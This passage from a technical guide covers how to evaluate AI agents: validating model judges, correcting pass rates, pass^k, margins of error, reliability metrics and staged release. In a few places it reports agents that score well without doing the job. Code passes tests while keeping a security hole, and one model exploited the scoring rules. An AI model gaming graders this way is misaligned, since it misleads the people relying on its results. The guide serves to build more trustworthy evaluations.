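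2. Draw transcripts at random from the kind of trials the judge will grade. Have two experienced staff label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. Give them exactly the information the judge gets, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did, so that any differences come from judgement and not from missing facts.
3. Settle their disagreements, and rewrite the question if its wording caused them.
4. Split the transcripts into a tuning set and a checking set. Keep all trials of the same task together, because they resemble one another.
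5. Run the judge on the tuning set, read every case in which it disagrees with staff, and revise its instructions.
6. Freeze the model and the instructions, run the judge on the checking set, and record its error rates.

Engineers need a separate checking set because they can keep adjusting the judge's instructions until they fit the particular transcripts in the tuning set. If they revise the judge after seeing the checking results, they need new transcripts for the next check. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* also advises repeating the validation whenever the judge's model or the mix of tasks changes.

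Overall agreement is a poor summary of the result. If 90% of transcripts are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with staff 90% of the time. The shop should instead record the true-pass rate, which is the share of good transcripts that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad transcripts that it passes. Im's figures imply that his judge passed about 97% of good conversations and 92% of bad ones, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling them apart.

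### Correcting the pass rate

With those two rates, the shop can correct the score that the judge reports. Let *T* be the true share of good transcripts, *t* the true-pass rate and *f* the false-pass rate. The judge passes *T* × *t* of all transcripts correctly and (1 − *T*) × *f* of them wrongly. Adding these gives

observed rate = *T* × *t* + (1 − *T*) × *f* = *f* + *T* × (*t* − *f*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*t* − *f*) gives

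true pass rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose the judge passes 74% of the shop's transcripts and has a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 20%. The corrected rate is (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.54 / 0.70, or about 77%. As a check, suppose 771 of 1,000 transcripts are good. The judge passes 694 of the good ones and 46 of the 229 bad ones, for a total of 740, or 74%.

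Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges. By this formula, an imperfect judge also makes differences look smaller than they are. With these error rates, a real improvement of ten percentage points raises the observed score by only seven.

The 77% is uncertain because the shop estimated both error rates from a sample of labels. Suppose it labelled 100 good and 100 bad transcripts, and the judge then graded 1,000 others. The method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 86%. With 20 labels of each kind, the interval would run from 63% to 100%. Having the judge grade a million transcripts instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce the uncertainty, since most of it comes from the labels.

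For a single estimate, the shop would do better to skip the correction. If staff labelled 200 transcripts chosen at random and 77% were good, the interval would be narrower, at about 71% to 83%. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a public set of human preferences, labels alone gave a more precise estimate in every case, although a judge was more precise on an easier benchmark. Correcting a judge like the shop's is worthwhile mainly when the shop can reuse the judge's error rates on later batches without labelling each batch.

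### When the correction fails

Reusing the error rates is safe if only the share of good transcripts changes, but not if the kinds of run change, because the false-pass rate is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose the judge passes 5% of transcripts with a wrong amount and 50% of those with a false statement about the policy. If two-thirds of failures are wrong amounts and the rest are false statements, the false-pass rate is 20%, and it rises if false statements make up a larger share.

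If the engineers fix every wrong amount, the true pass rate rises from 77% to 92%. The remaining failures are all false statements, so the false-pass rate rises from 20% to 50%. If the shop keeps using 20%, the formula gives a pass rate of 96%, and the shop will think about 4% of transcripts are still bad when the real figure is nearly 8%.

Comparisons between versions are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Using labels from only one model to correct both scores widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones. When the shop compares two versions of its agent, it should label transcripts from both.

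A corrected score above 100% or below zero is a useful warning that the correction is unreliable. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100% because the scored cases were easier than those used to measure the judges' errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports corrected rates below zero where the researchers had only three labels of one kind. The formula is also useless when a grader never finds a fault, because no calculation can recover defects from a score of zero. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though people confirmed 23 defects in them.

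### A passing grade for a bad result

A grader can work as designed and still pass a bad result. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related coding tasks to agents built on seven frameworks. Among 1,030 attempts, they confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed the available functional checks but contained a security weakness.

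In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from outside input, which could let an attacker run commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed. Across the 170 cases, agents left out a needed protection in 48%, introduced a new weakness in 31% and built an incomplete defence in 21%. Some of the frameworks had a second agent review the code, but in the confirmed cases the reviewer rarely caught the weakness.

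These figures don't measure how often coding agents fail silently. Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and they used only GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models. They also manually reviewed only the 252 attempts that automated security checks had flagged, so they may have missed other weaknesses. The cases do show that adding more tests may not help if none of them covers security.

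The kettle transcript is a milder example, since the payment was right but the promise about it was wrong. To find gaps like this, the shop can go through its specification line by line, check which grader would detect the agent breaking each rule, and mark any rule without a grader as untested.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the job

An agent can also score well for the wrong reason. Arize recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, who tested a newer model on data analysis and found that it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. When he read the transcripts, he saw that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which by chance avoided a fault in the harness. After he fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared. This could have happened without the model trying to cheat, and the score alone could not have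 revealed the problem.

Optimising for a grader makes this more likely. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described a model that scored highly but produced terrible results because it had learned the scoring rules. The same can happen without training. If the shop's engineers keep every prompt change that raises the judge's score, they will keep some that don't improve the agent, such as longer apologies. The false-pass rate they measured beforehand will then be too low, so they need new labels after a long round of changes.

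The best way to keep an agent from passing without doing the task is to grade something it can't easily fake. If the agent can close support tickets, it can pass a grader that checks for a closed ticket without helping anyone. For refunds, checking the payment record is much safer because only the refund tool can write to it.

Some qualities, such as maintainability, security and taste in code, have no agreed test. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that taste, such as knowing where to make a change, was largely what distinguished an excellent senior developer, but didn't know how to define or measure it. Teams broke the work into the smallest parts that someone could judge, used executable checks first and turned to a model judge only when necessary. In the survey, 78.2% rated this layered approach, combined with regular updates to the tests, as effective, and 70.5% said the same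 of using results from live use. For maintainability, a team might measure how long the next change to the code takes, though this result comes late and depends on who makes the change.

The shop has a similar problem judging whether its agent treats angry customers well. It could ask two experienced staff members to read pairs of transcripts, in which two versions of the agent answer the same complaint, and each choose the better one. If they agree only about half the time, as they would by guessing, the shop has no good grounds for saying either version handles anger better.

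## Running repeated trials and measuring reliability

A single trial shows only what the agent did on one occasion, however accurate the grader is. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. A team that saw only one of these scores would have thought the model either nearly competent or nearly useless. Repeated trials give a fairer picture, but the team then has to choose how to summarise the results and work out how far to trust the summary.

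### One success or every success

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

At a success rate of 75% and three trials, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

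Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect a good result every time. A coding agent can make several attempts if software tests then pick one that works, but the refund agent can't, because a wrong attempt may already have paid someone. For the shop, pass^3 is the chance that three customers with the same complaint about a cracked kettle all get the right result.

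A team should calculate these measures for each task and then average them. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task in an "even" suite. In a "split" suite, it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest. Both suites have a mean of 75%, but pass^3 is 42% for the even suite and (100% + 12.5%) / 2, or about 56%, for the split one. Cubing the mean would give 42% for both. The split suite is easier to improve, because the engineers know which half of the tasks needs work.

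In practice the team doesn't know *p* and has to estimate these measures from *n* trials, of which *c* succeeded. The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. If the agent passes four trials out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three trials contain only passes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% pass rate would give 51%, and on average this method overstates the agent's reliability. For pass@k, the estimate is one minus the share of groups of *k* trials that contain only failures.

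Repeating each task quickly increases the number of trials an evaluation needs. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, needed 6,750 trials to test 30 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 75 tasks.

### Consistency on 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Code checked each run by comparing the final database with the required one. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

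| Model | Successful trials | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed | Share of tasks passed at least once that the model passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 222 | 25% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed in every trial. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.4 but was far more consistent. Many of Astra's failures came from 147 tasks that it never passed, and a company that could recognise such requests could send them to staff. GPT-5.4 passed 334 tasks in some trials and failed them in others, which makes its failures harder to avoid.

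Some of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed may be faulty, but most are not. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 were possible. Some of the variation also came from outside the agents, because Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures and had a model write new customer replies in each trial.

### The margin of error

A test suite samples the requests the agent could receive, so its score depends partly on which tasks the team happened to write. If the agent attempts 50 tasks once each and passes 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or 6.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 63% and 87%. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

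This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of a larger set. The shop's first suite over-represents difficult requests, so the interval applies only to that mix of requests.

### Why more trials do not replace more tasks

Running the same 50 tasks again removes only part of the uncertainty. Li and colleagues divide the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / trials per task) / number of tasks

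Adding tasks reduces both the within-task and between-task parts of the variance, while adding trials per task reduces only the within-task part. The table shows the 95% margin for the two invented suites, assuming the shop can run 500 trials.

| How the shop uses 500 trials | Even suite | Split suite |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one trial each | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 tasks, five trials each | 3.8 points | 5.8 points |
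| 50 tasks, ten trials each | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |

All tasks in the even suite are equally hard, so it makes no difference which ones the shop tries. In the split suite, a sample of 50 might by chance contain too many of the harder tasks, and repeating those 50 can't correct that. Real suites are more like the split one.

Test designers can easily overstate their sample size by counting repeated trials of the same task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment on 36 coding tasks whose designers originally counted each repeat towards the sample size. They later treated the task as the unit of analysis, which left them with a sample of 36, and concluded that only more tasks would have given the experiment more power.

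Repeated trials are still worth running, partly because adding a trial takes much less effort than adding a task. With 50 tasks in the split suite, going from one trial to five reduces the margin from 12 points to 8.2. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to 6.9, so about five is sensible for most purposes.

Repeated trials also reveal unstable tasks that an average score hides. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others, and an engineer should look at those first.

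The shop may also want to know only whether a change has affected the agent's performance on these particular 50 tasks. The variance between tasks then doesn't matter, and the shop can find out by running more trials. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of their 500-task suite this takes at the typical level of noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, each version needs two runs if the improvement is five points, nine if it is two points and 36 if it is one point. In a similar suite of 50 tasks, the noise would be about three times as large, and detecting a five-point improvement would take about 15 runs of each version.

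### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the old version of the refund agent passes 36 of 50 tasks and the new one passes 41 of the same 50. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the shop can compare them task by task. The new version passes seven tasks that the old one fails, and fails two that the old one passes. With these paired results, the 95% margin on the ten-point difference is about 11 points. It would be about 16 points if the versions had attempted different tasks, because differences in difficulty between the tasks would add noise.

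Even so, the improvement could be luck. McNemar's test uses only the nine tasks on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. A split of ten to two would be better evidence of a real improvement, because one at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

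In real tests, pairing can reveal much smaller gaps between models. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 game-programming tasks, could typically detect a gap of 9.2 points between two models with paired results, but only a gap of 18.3 points without pairing. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) avoids judging a difference by whether two models' separate intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals can conceal a clear difference because each interval includes the effect of tasks that are hard for every model.

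With several trials per task, the team can subtract one version's success rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. *MARO* (2026) follows this method, which Miller recommended in 2024 along with standard errors that allow for groups of related tasks. The shop would have such a group if it wrote five wordings of the kettle complaint, since an agent that mishandles one may well mishandle all five. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare whether an agent passes each task in every trial, which would show the shop whether a change had made the agent more consistent. A live A/B test can't pair results this way, because each customer uses only one version.

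### Noise from machines and judges

Statistical margins assume that the test conditions stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which engineers ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six set-ups, changing only the computing resources available to the agent. The strictest set-up stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest set-up.

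Fewer crashes explain part of this. When the engineers allowed three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of trials to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed, since most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages, which in effect made the test easier. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

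Anthropic advises being skeptical of leads of less than three points between coding agents unless their set-ups match. The refund agent needs little memory, so differences in set-up should affect its results less, but slow or overloaded services could still cause timeouts. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though they didn't measure this. The shop can guard against this variation by alternating trials of the two versions instead of testing one in the morning and the other at night.

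A model judge adds its own noise to the scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, full reruns of two agents gave scores with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. Regrading unchanged transcripts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. These figures are rough because each comes from only three repeats, but a one-point change in score may come from the judge rather than the agent.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem and can make an agent perform worse. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this, one coding agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

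### What 300 clean trials prove

A pass rate isn't enough for a failure as serious as revealing another customer's address. Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent trials without doing so. If its true disclosure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 runs a day, the agent could still disclose about ten addresses a day.

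Dividing three by the number of trials without a violation gives an approximate upper bound on the violation rate. Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single violation in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the shop ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent revealed addresses only for certain kinds of request, the repeats would add little information. The bound could then be close to 3/30, or 10%.

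Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. They also point out that calculating a failure rate requires the number of opportunities for failure as well as the number of failures. The shop's record should therefore include the agent's version, the kinds of request and the number of trials, not just "no disclosures so far".

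Some reliability targets are too strict for ordinary testing to confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest level of an industrial safety standard, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Supporting that figure through testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure. For its worst failures, the shop is better off relying on limits, such as giving the agent only one customer's order, and using trials to check that those limits work.

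### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Success rates also don't show whether an agent copes with a broken tool or can recognise its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions, and defined twelve metrics for them, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
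| Consistency | Outcome | The agent passes a task every time or fails it every time |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | It takes the same kinds of action in each trial |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | It uses similar amounts of time, money and computation |
| Robustness | Faults | It succeeds about as often when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | It succeeds about as often when data formats or tool interfaces change |
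| Robustness | Prompt | It succeeds about as often when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | It is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is close to the actual result in each case |
| Safety | Compliance | It breaks rules in few tasks |
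| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that do occur do little harm |

Four formulas show how the dimensions work:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

fault robustness = success rate with faults / success rate without faults, up to a maximum of 1

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks)

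In the even suite, every task has *p* = 0.75, so outcome consistency is (1.5 − 1)², or 0.25. In the split suite, half the tasks score 1 and the other half score 0, for an average of 0.50.

These values assume unlimited trials. With only five trials per task, the two suites would average about 0.40 and 0.60, because trials can agree by luck, which raises the score. A team should therefore compare only scores based on the same number of trials. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, explains that an earlier version of the formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The corrected version describes how much the observed trials agreed.

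An agent that passes 80% of tasks normally and 76% when tools fail scores 0.95 on fault robustness. An agent that passes 20% in both conditions scores 1, so this metric means little without the success rate.

The Brier score counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and compares that result with the agent's stated confidence. If the refund agent says it is 90% confident, the squared error is 0.01 when the refund is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The score here is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. An agent that always states 90% and succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.79. Stating 75% every time would raise the score only to 0.81, because the agent would still give the same confidence for right and wrong refunds.

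### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. They also ran tests with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded tasks, for which GPT-4o wrote five rewordings per task. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for violations.

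| Dimension | Improved in newer models | Little or no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No clear gain across both benchmarks | Outcomes and use of resources |
| Robustness | Handling of reworded requests, modestly | Faults and changed formats, where most scores were already near 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, and discrimination on τ-bench | Discrimination on GAIA, which worsened in some recent models |
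| Safety | Fewer violations | Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation |

Success rates rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each trial but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

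Overall reliability rose slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was already high for most models and had little room to grow. The high scores for handling faults may also reflect an easy test. The researchers describe a 20% chance of a fault in each call, but their pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment worked that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error.

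On τ-bench, most models' confidence was little better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop's fixed rules for passing cases to staff are therefore safer than letting the agent decide when to ask for help. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so small differences between models are weak evidence.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models. Its newest models from each company were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The team had blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including reading an input file that contained them.

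Results from Li and colleagues suggest that consistency has since improved. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every trial on 25% of the tasks it passed at least once, and Opus 5 did so on 60%. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 28% with GPT-5.4 to 64% with GPT-6 Astra, although it was 19% with GPT-5.6-sol, released between them. These results come from one benchmark and use a different measure from Rabanser and colleagues', and they don't show why the newer models vary less. Still, the lack of progress Rabanser and colleagues found may not apply to the latest models.

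### Whether better models make these metrics redundant

Two agents with the same success rate below 100% can fail in very different ways. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would therefore be enough to make them reliable if accuracy reached 100%, but they reply that agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

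Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, for example, have success rates about one point apart but differ greatly in consistency. But the objection gets stronger as success rates rise. At a mean success rate of 75%, pass^3 can be anywhere from 42% to 75%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks. At 99%, it can only be between 97% and 99%. For routine refunds that the agent almost always gets right, the shop would learn little from measuring consistency separately and more from testing reworded complaints and broken tools. The consistency measure is still useful for complicated partial returns.

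### When consistency is unwanted

Consistency can also be the wrong goal. A brainstorming tool shouldn't give the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the framework can reweight a metric or leave it out.

That is reasonable for a single product. The shop wants the same decision for the same claim, but it doesn't mind whether the agent asks for the order number or the postcode first, so it can drop the two metrics for actions. However, an overall score is less meaningful when each team chooses its own weights, and a ranking based on equal weights may put the wrong agent first for a particular job.

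An agent can also score high on consistency while failing most of its tasks. The least accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the top-ranked agent's 0.83, because it failed so regularly. If the refund agent wrongly refused every claim involving a gift card, it would be perfectly consistent on those tasks. The shop should read the consistency score next to the success rate for each kind of request.

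### Keeping safety out of the average

Princeton's *Methodology* defines the overall reliability score as the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, and reports safety separately. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, which an average would hide. They treat safety as a constraint, so gains elsewhere can't offset any decline in it. They acknowledge that this leaves the overall score incomplete, so someone who looks only at the ranking could choose a consistent but dangerous agent.

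Leaving safety out is the better choice, but the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. The second-ranked agent on the dashboard scored 0.97 for safety, even though it had violations in 6% of its tasks. At the refund agent's volume, that rate would mean violations in 60 runs a day. The researchers weight each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, so very different records can produce the same score. A score of 0.99 over 300 tasks could come from 12 minor slips or from three disclosures of another customer's address. The shop should therefore count each type of violation separately and report the number of trials beside each count.

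## Releasing a version and changing the model

Before it sees any test results, the refund shop should decide which ones would stop a release. After weeks of work on a new version, a team can usually find a reason to excuse a disappointing score. Tests with simulated customers can't reveal every problem, so the shop should release the agent in steps that bring it gradually closer to handling real money.

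### From the regression suite to every customer

| Stage | Evidence it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | The new version still does what the old one did | Requests for which nobody wrote a task |
| Trials for serious violations | An upper bound on how often they happen | Violations rarer than the bound |
| Transcript review | Problems that have no grader | Most problems in fewer than 1% of runs |
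| Internal use | How the finished product copes with people who improvise | Habits that staff and customers don't share |
| Proposals only | Decisions on real requests, next to those of staff | How customers react to the agent itself |
| Small share of traffic | Real payments and reactions, with limited losses | Small differences and rare harm |
| Wider release | Enough runs to measure small differences | Slow changes, which require monitoring |

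Anthropic compares such a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the stages miss different problems. If simulated customers and staff testers both answer the agent within a minute, neither stage will show what happens when a customer replies hours later.

The sample for transcript review can be fairly small. Fifty transcripts chosen at random have a 92% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 5% of runs, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%.

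In the proposals-only stage, the agent reads real requests and recommends decisions, but staff make them. This adds little work if staff already handle the requests. They should decide before they see the recommendation, because people tend to agree with a suggestion they have seen. Neople's first customer-support product, which only drafted replies, used a version of this stage.

### The refund agent's release rule

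The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|
| Regression suite | 50 tasks, five trials each, and no task fails more than once |
| Serious violations | None in 300 varied trials, or at any later stage |
| Transcript review | Two staff read 50 random transcripts and every failure, and find no new problem that would cost a customer money |
| Internal use | Ten employees use the exact version that customers will get for three days, and leave no serious fault unfixed |
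| Proposals only | The agent agrees with staff on at least 95% of 400 requests |
| 5% of traffic | Seven days with a payment ceiling of $2,500 a day, and fewer than 14 wrong decisions in about 350 runs |
| 50% of traffic, then all | One week at 50%, with no sign that the resolved rate has fallen by three points or more |

A serious violation is a payment without an identity match or anything on the specification's "never" list, such as revealing another customer's data.

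The shop can check whether thresholds like these are sensible. If a good version passes each regression task 99% of the time, it will break the regression rule by chance in about one release out of 20. If a change has cut the success rate on one task to 50%, the rule will catch it about four times out of five. At the 5% stage, staff check every decision. An agent that gets 2% of decisions wrong has about a 1% chance of reaching 14 errors, while one that gets 5% wrong has about a five in six chance.

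The head of customer service may override any condition except the one on serious violations, which nobody may override. An override should be in writing, give a reason and expire on a set date. After a serious violation, the engineers have to fix the cause, add a task for it and start again from the regression suite. Any engineer or support worker on duty may stop a release without asking, because a needless pause does much less harm than a day of wrong payments.

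### A tested way back

Rolling back means returning customers to the previous version. The shop has to store that version as a bundle of the model's exact name, the instructions, the harness, the tool descriptions and the settings. If the engineers restore only the old instructions, they may create a combination that nobody has tested.

The 5% stage is a good time to rehearse a rollback. The engineers can switch those customers back to the old version, time how long it takes and check that the old version can read records the new one wrote. They also need a rule for conversations in progress. A conversation can normally finish on the version that started it, but staff should take over after a serious violation.

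A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, so the 5% stage has its own payment ceiling. A rollback also fails if the provider has withdrawn the old model. In that case the shop needs another fallback, such as sending all refund requests to staff.

### Testing two versions on real customers

For an A/B test, the shop should randomly assign customers, rather than single runs, to the old or new version, so that someone who writes twice doesn't meet both. Suppose the shop counts a request as resolved if the customer doesn't write about it again within seven days. The old version resolves 75% of requests, and the shop wants to know whether the new one resolves 78%. The number of runs it needs for each version is

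*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for a difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here *n* is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1716) / 0.0009, or about 3,100. The two versions together need about 6,200 runs, which takes roughly six days at 1,000 runs a day. A full week is better because weekend customers may differ, and the shop then has to wait another seven days to see who writes back.

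Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 75% to 76% takes about 29,000 runs per version, or 58 days. With only 5% of traffic going to the new version, detecting a three-point rise would take about a month, so the 5% stage is useful for catching bad failures but not for measuring modest improvements.

The shop also has to decide in advance how long the test will run. If it checked the results every day for six days and stopped as soon as a difference seemed significant, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 15%.

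### When a better result is worse

An A/B test will usually miss rare harms. If the new version reveals another customer's address once in 10,000 runs, there is a 73% chance that this won't happen in 3,100 runs. After full release, it would happen about once every ten days.

The resolved rate can also rise because the agent is making mistakes that customers like. Suppose 6% of requests are late claims that the policy rejects, and half of those customers write back to argue. A version that wrongly paid all of these claims would raise the resolved rate by three points, the same improvement the shop hoped to see. Wrongly rejecting a claim can also count as a success, because a customer who is told she missed the deadline may believe it and never write again.

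Staff should therefore grade a random sample of resolved requests from both versions without knowing which version handled them. They should also check small groups separately, such as customers who paid by gift card. Reading the transcripts also helps explain why the versions' results differ, since an A/B test, as Anthropic notes, gives little information about the reason.

### Releasing on automated results alone

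Some companies let automated evaluations approve a change without human review. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56% of respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, compared with 75% in July.

Both samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% did not deploy agents, leaving about 118 who did. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If about 90 of those deployed agents and both samples were random, the 95% margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about 13 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall.

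But these were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely change tools that fast, so the surveys probably reached rather different companies. The August survey had a larger share of people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but this should have raised the August figure, because that group was more permissive than average in both months.

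An earlier survey of 157 enterprises, described in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that 66% allowed or planned to allow unreviewed releases. That percentage seems to include companies without agents, and the August figure is 47% when calculated the same way. Most of the drop was in the share planning to allow such releases, which fell from 33% to 20%. The share already allowing them fell from 34% to 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of a trend, and even weaker evidence that companies have changed their practices.

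In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test before deployment had seen an agent or feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of a customer within the past year. One failure was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how often releases fail. It is still a good reason for the shop to keep the 5% stage even when every test passes.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

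In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less intelligent work |
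| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it judged to be worthwhile. The tests couldn't show how much users would mind the worse results, and many users disagreed with the decision. They could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

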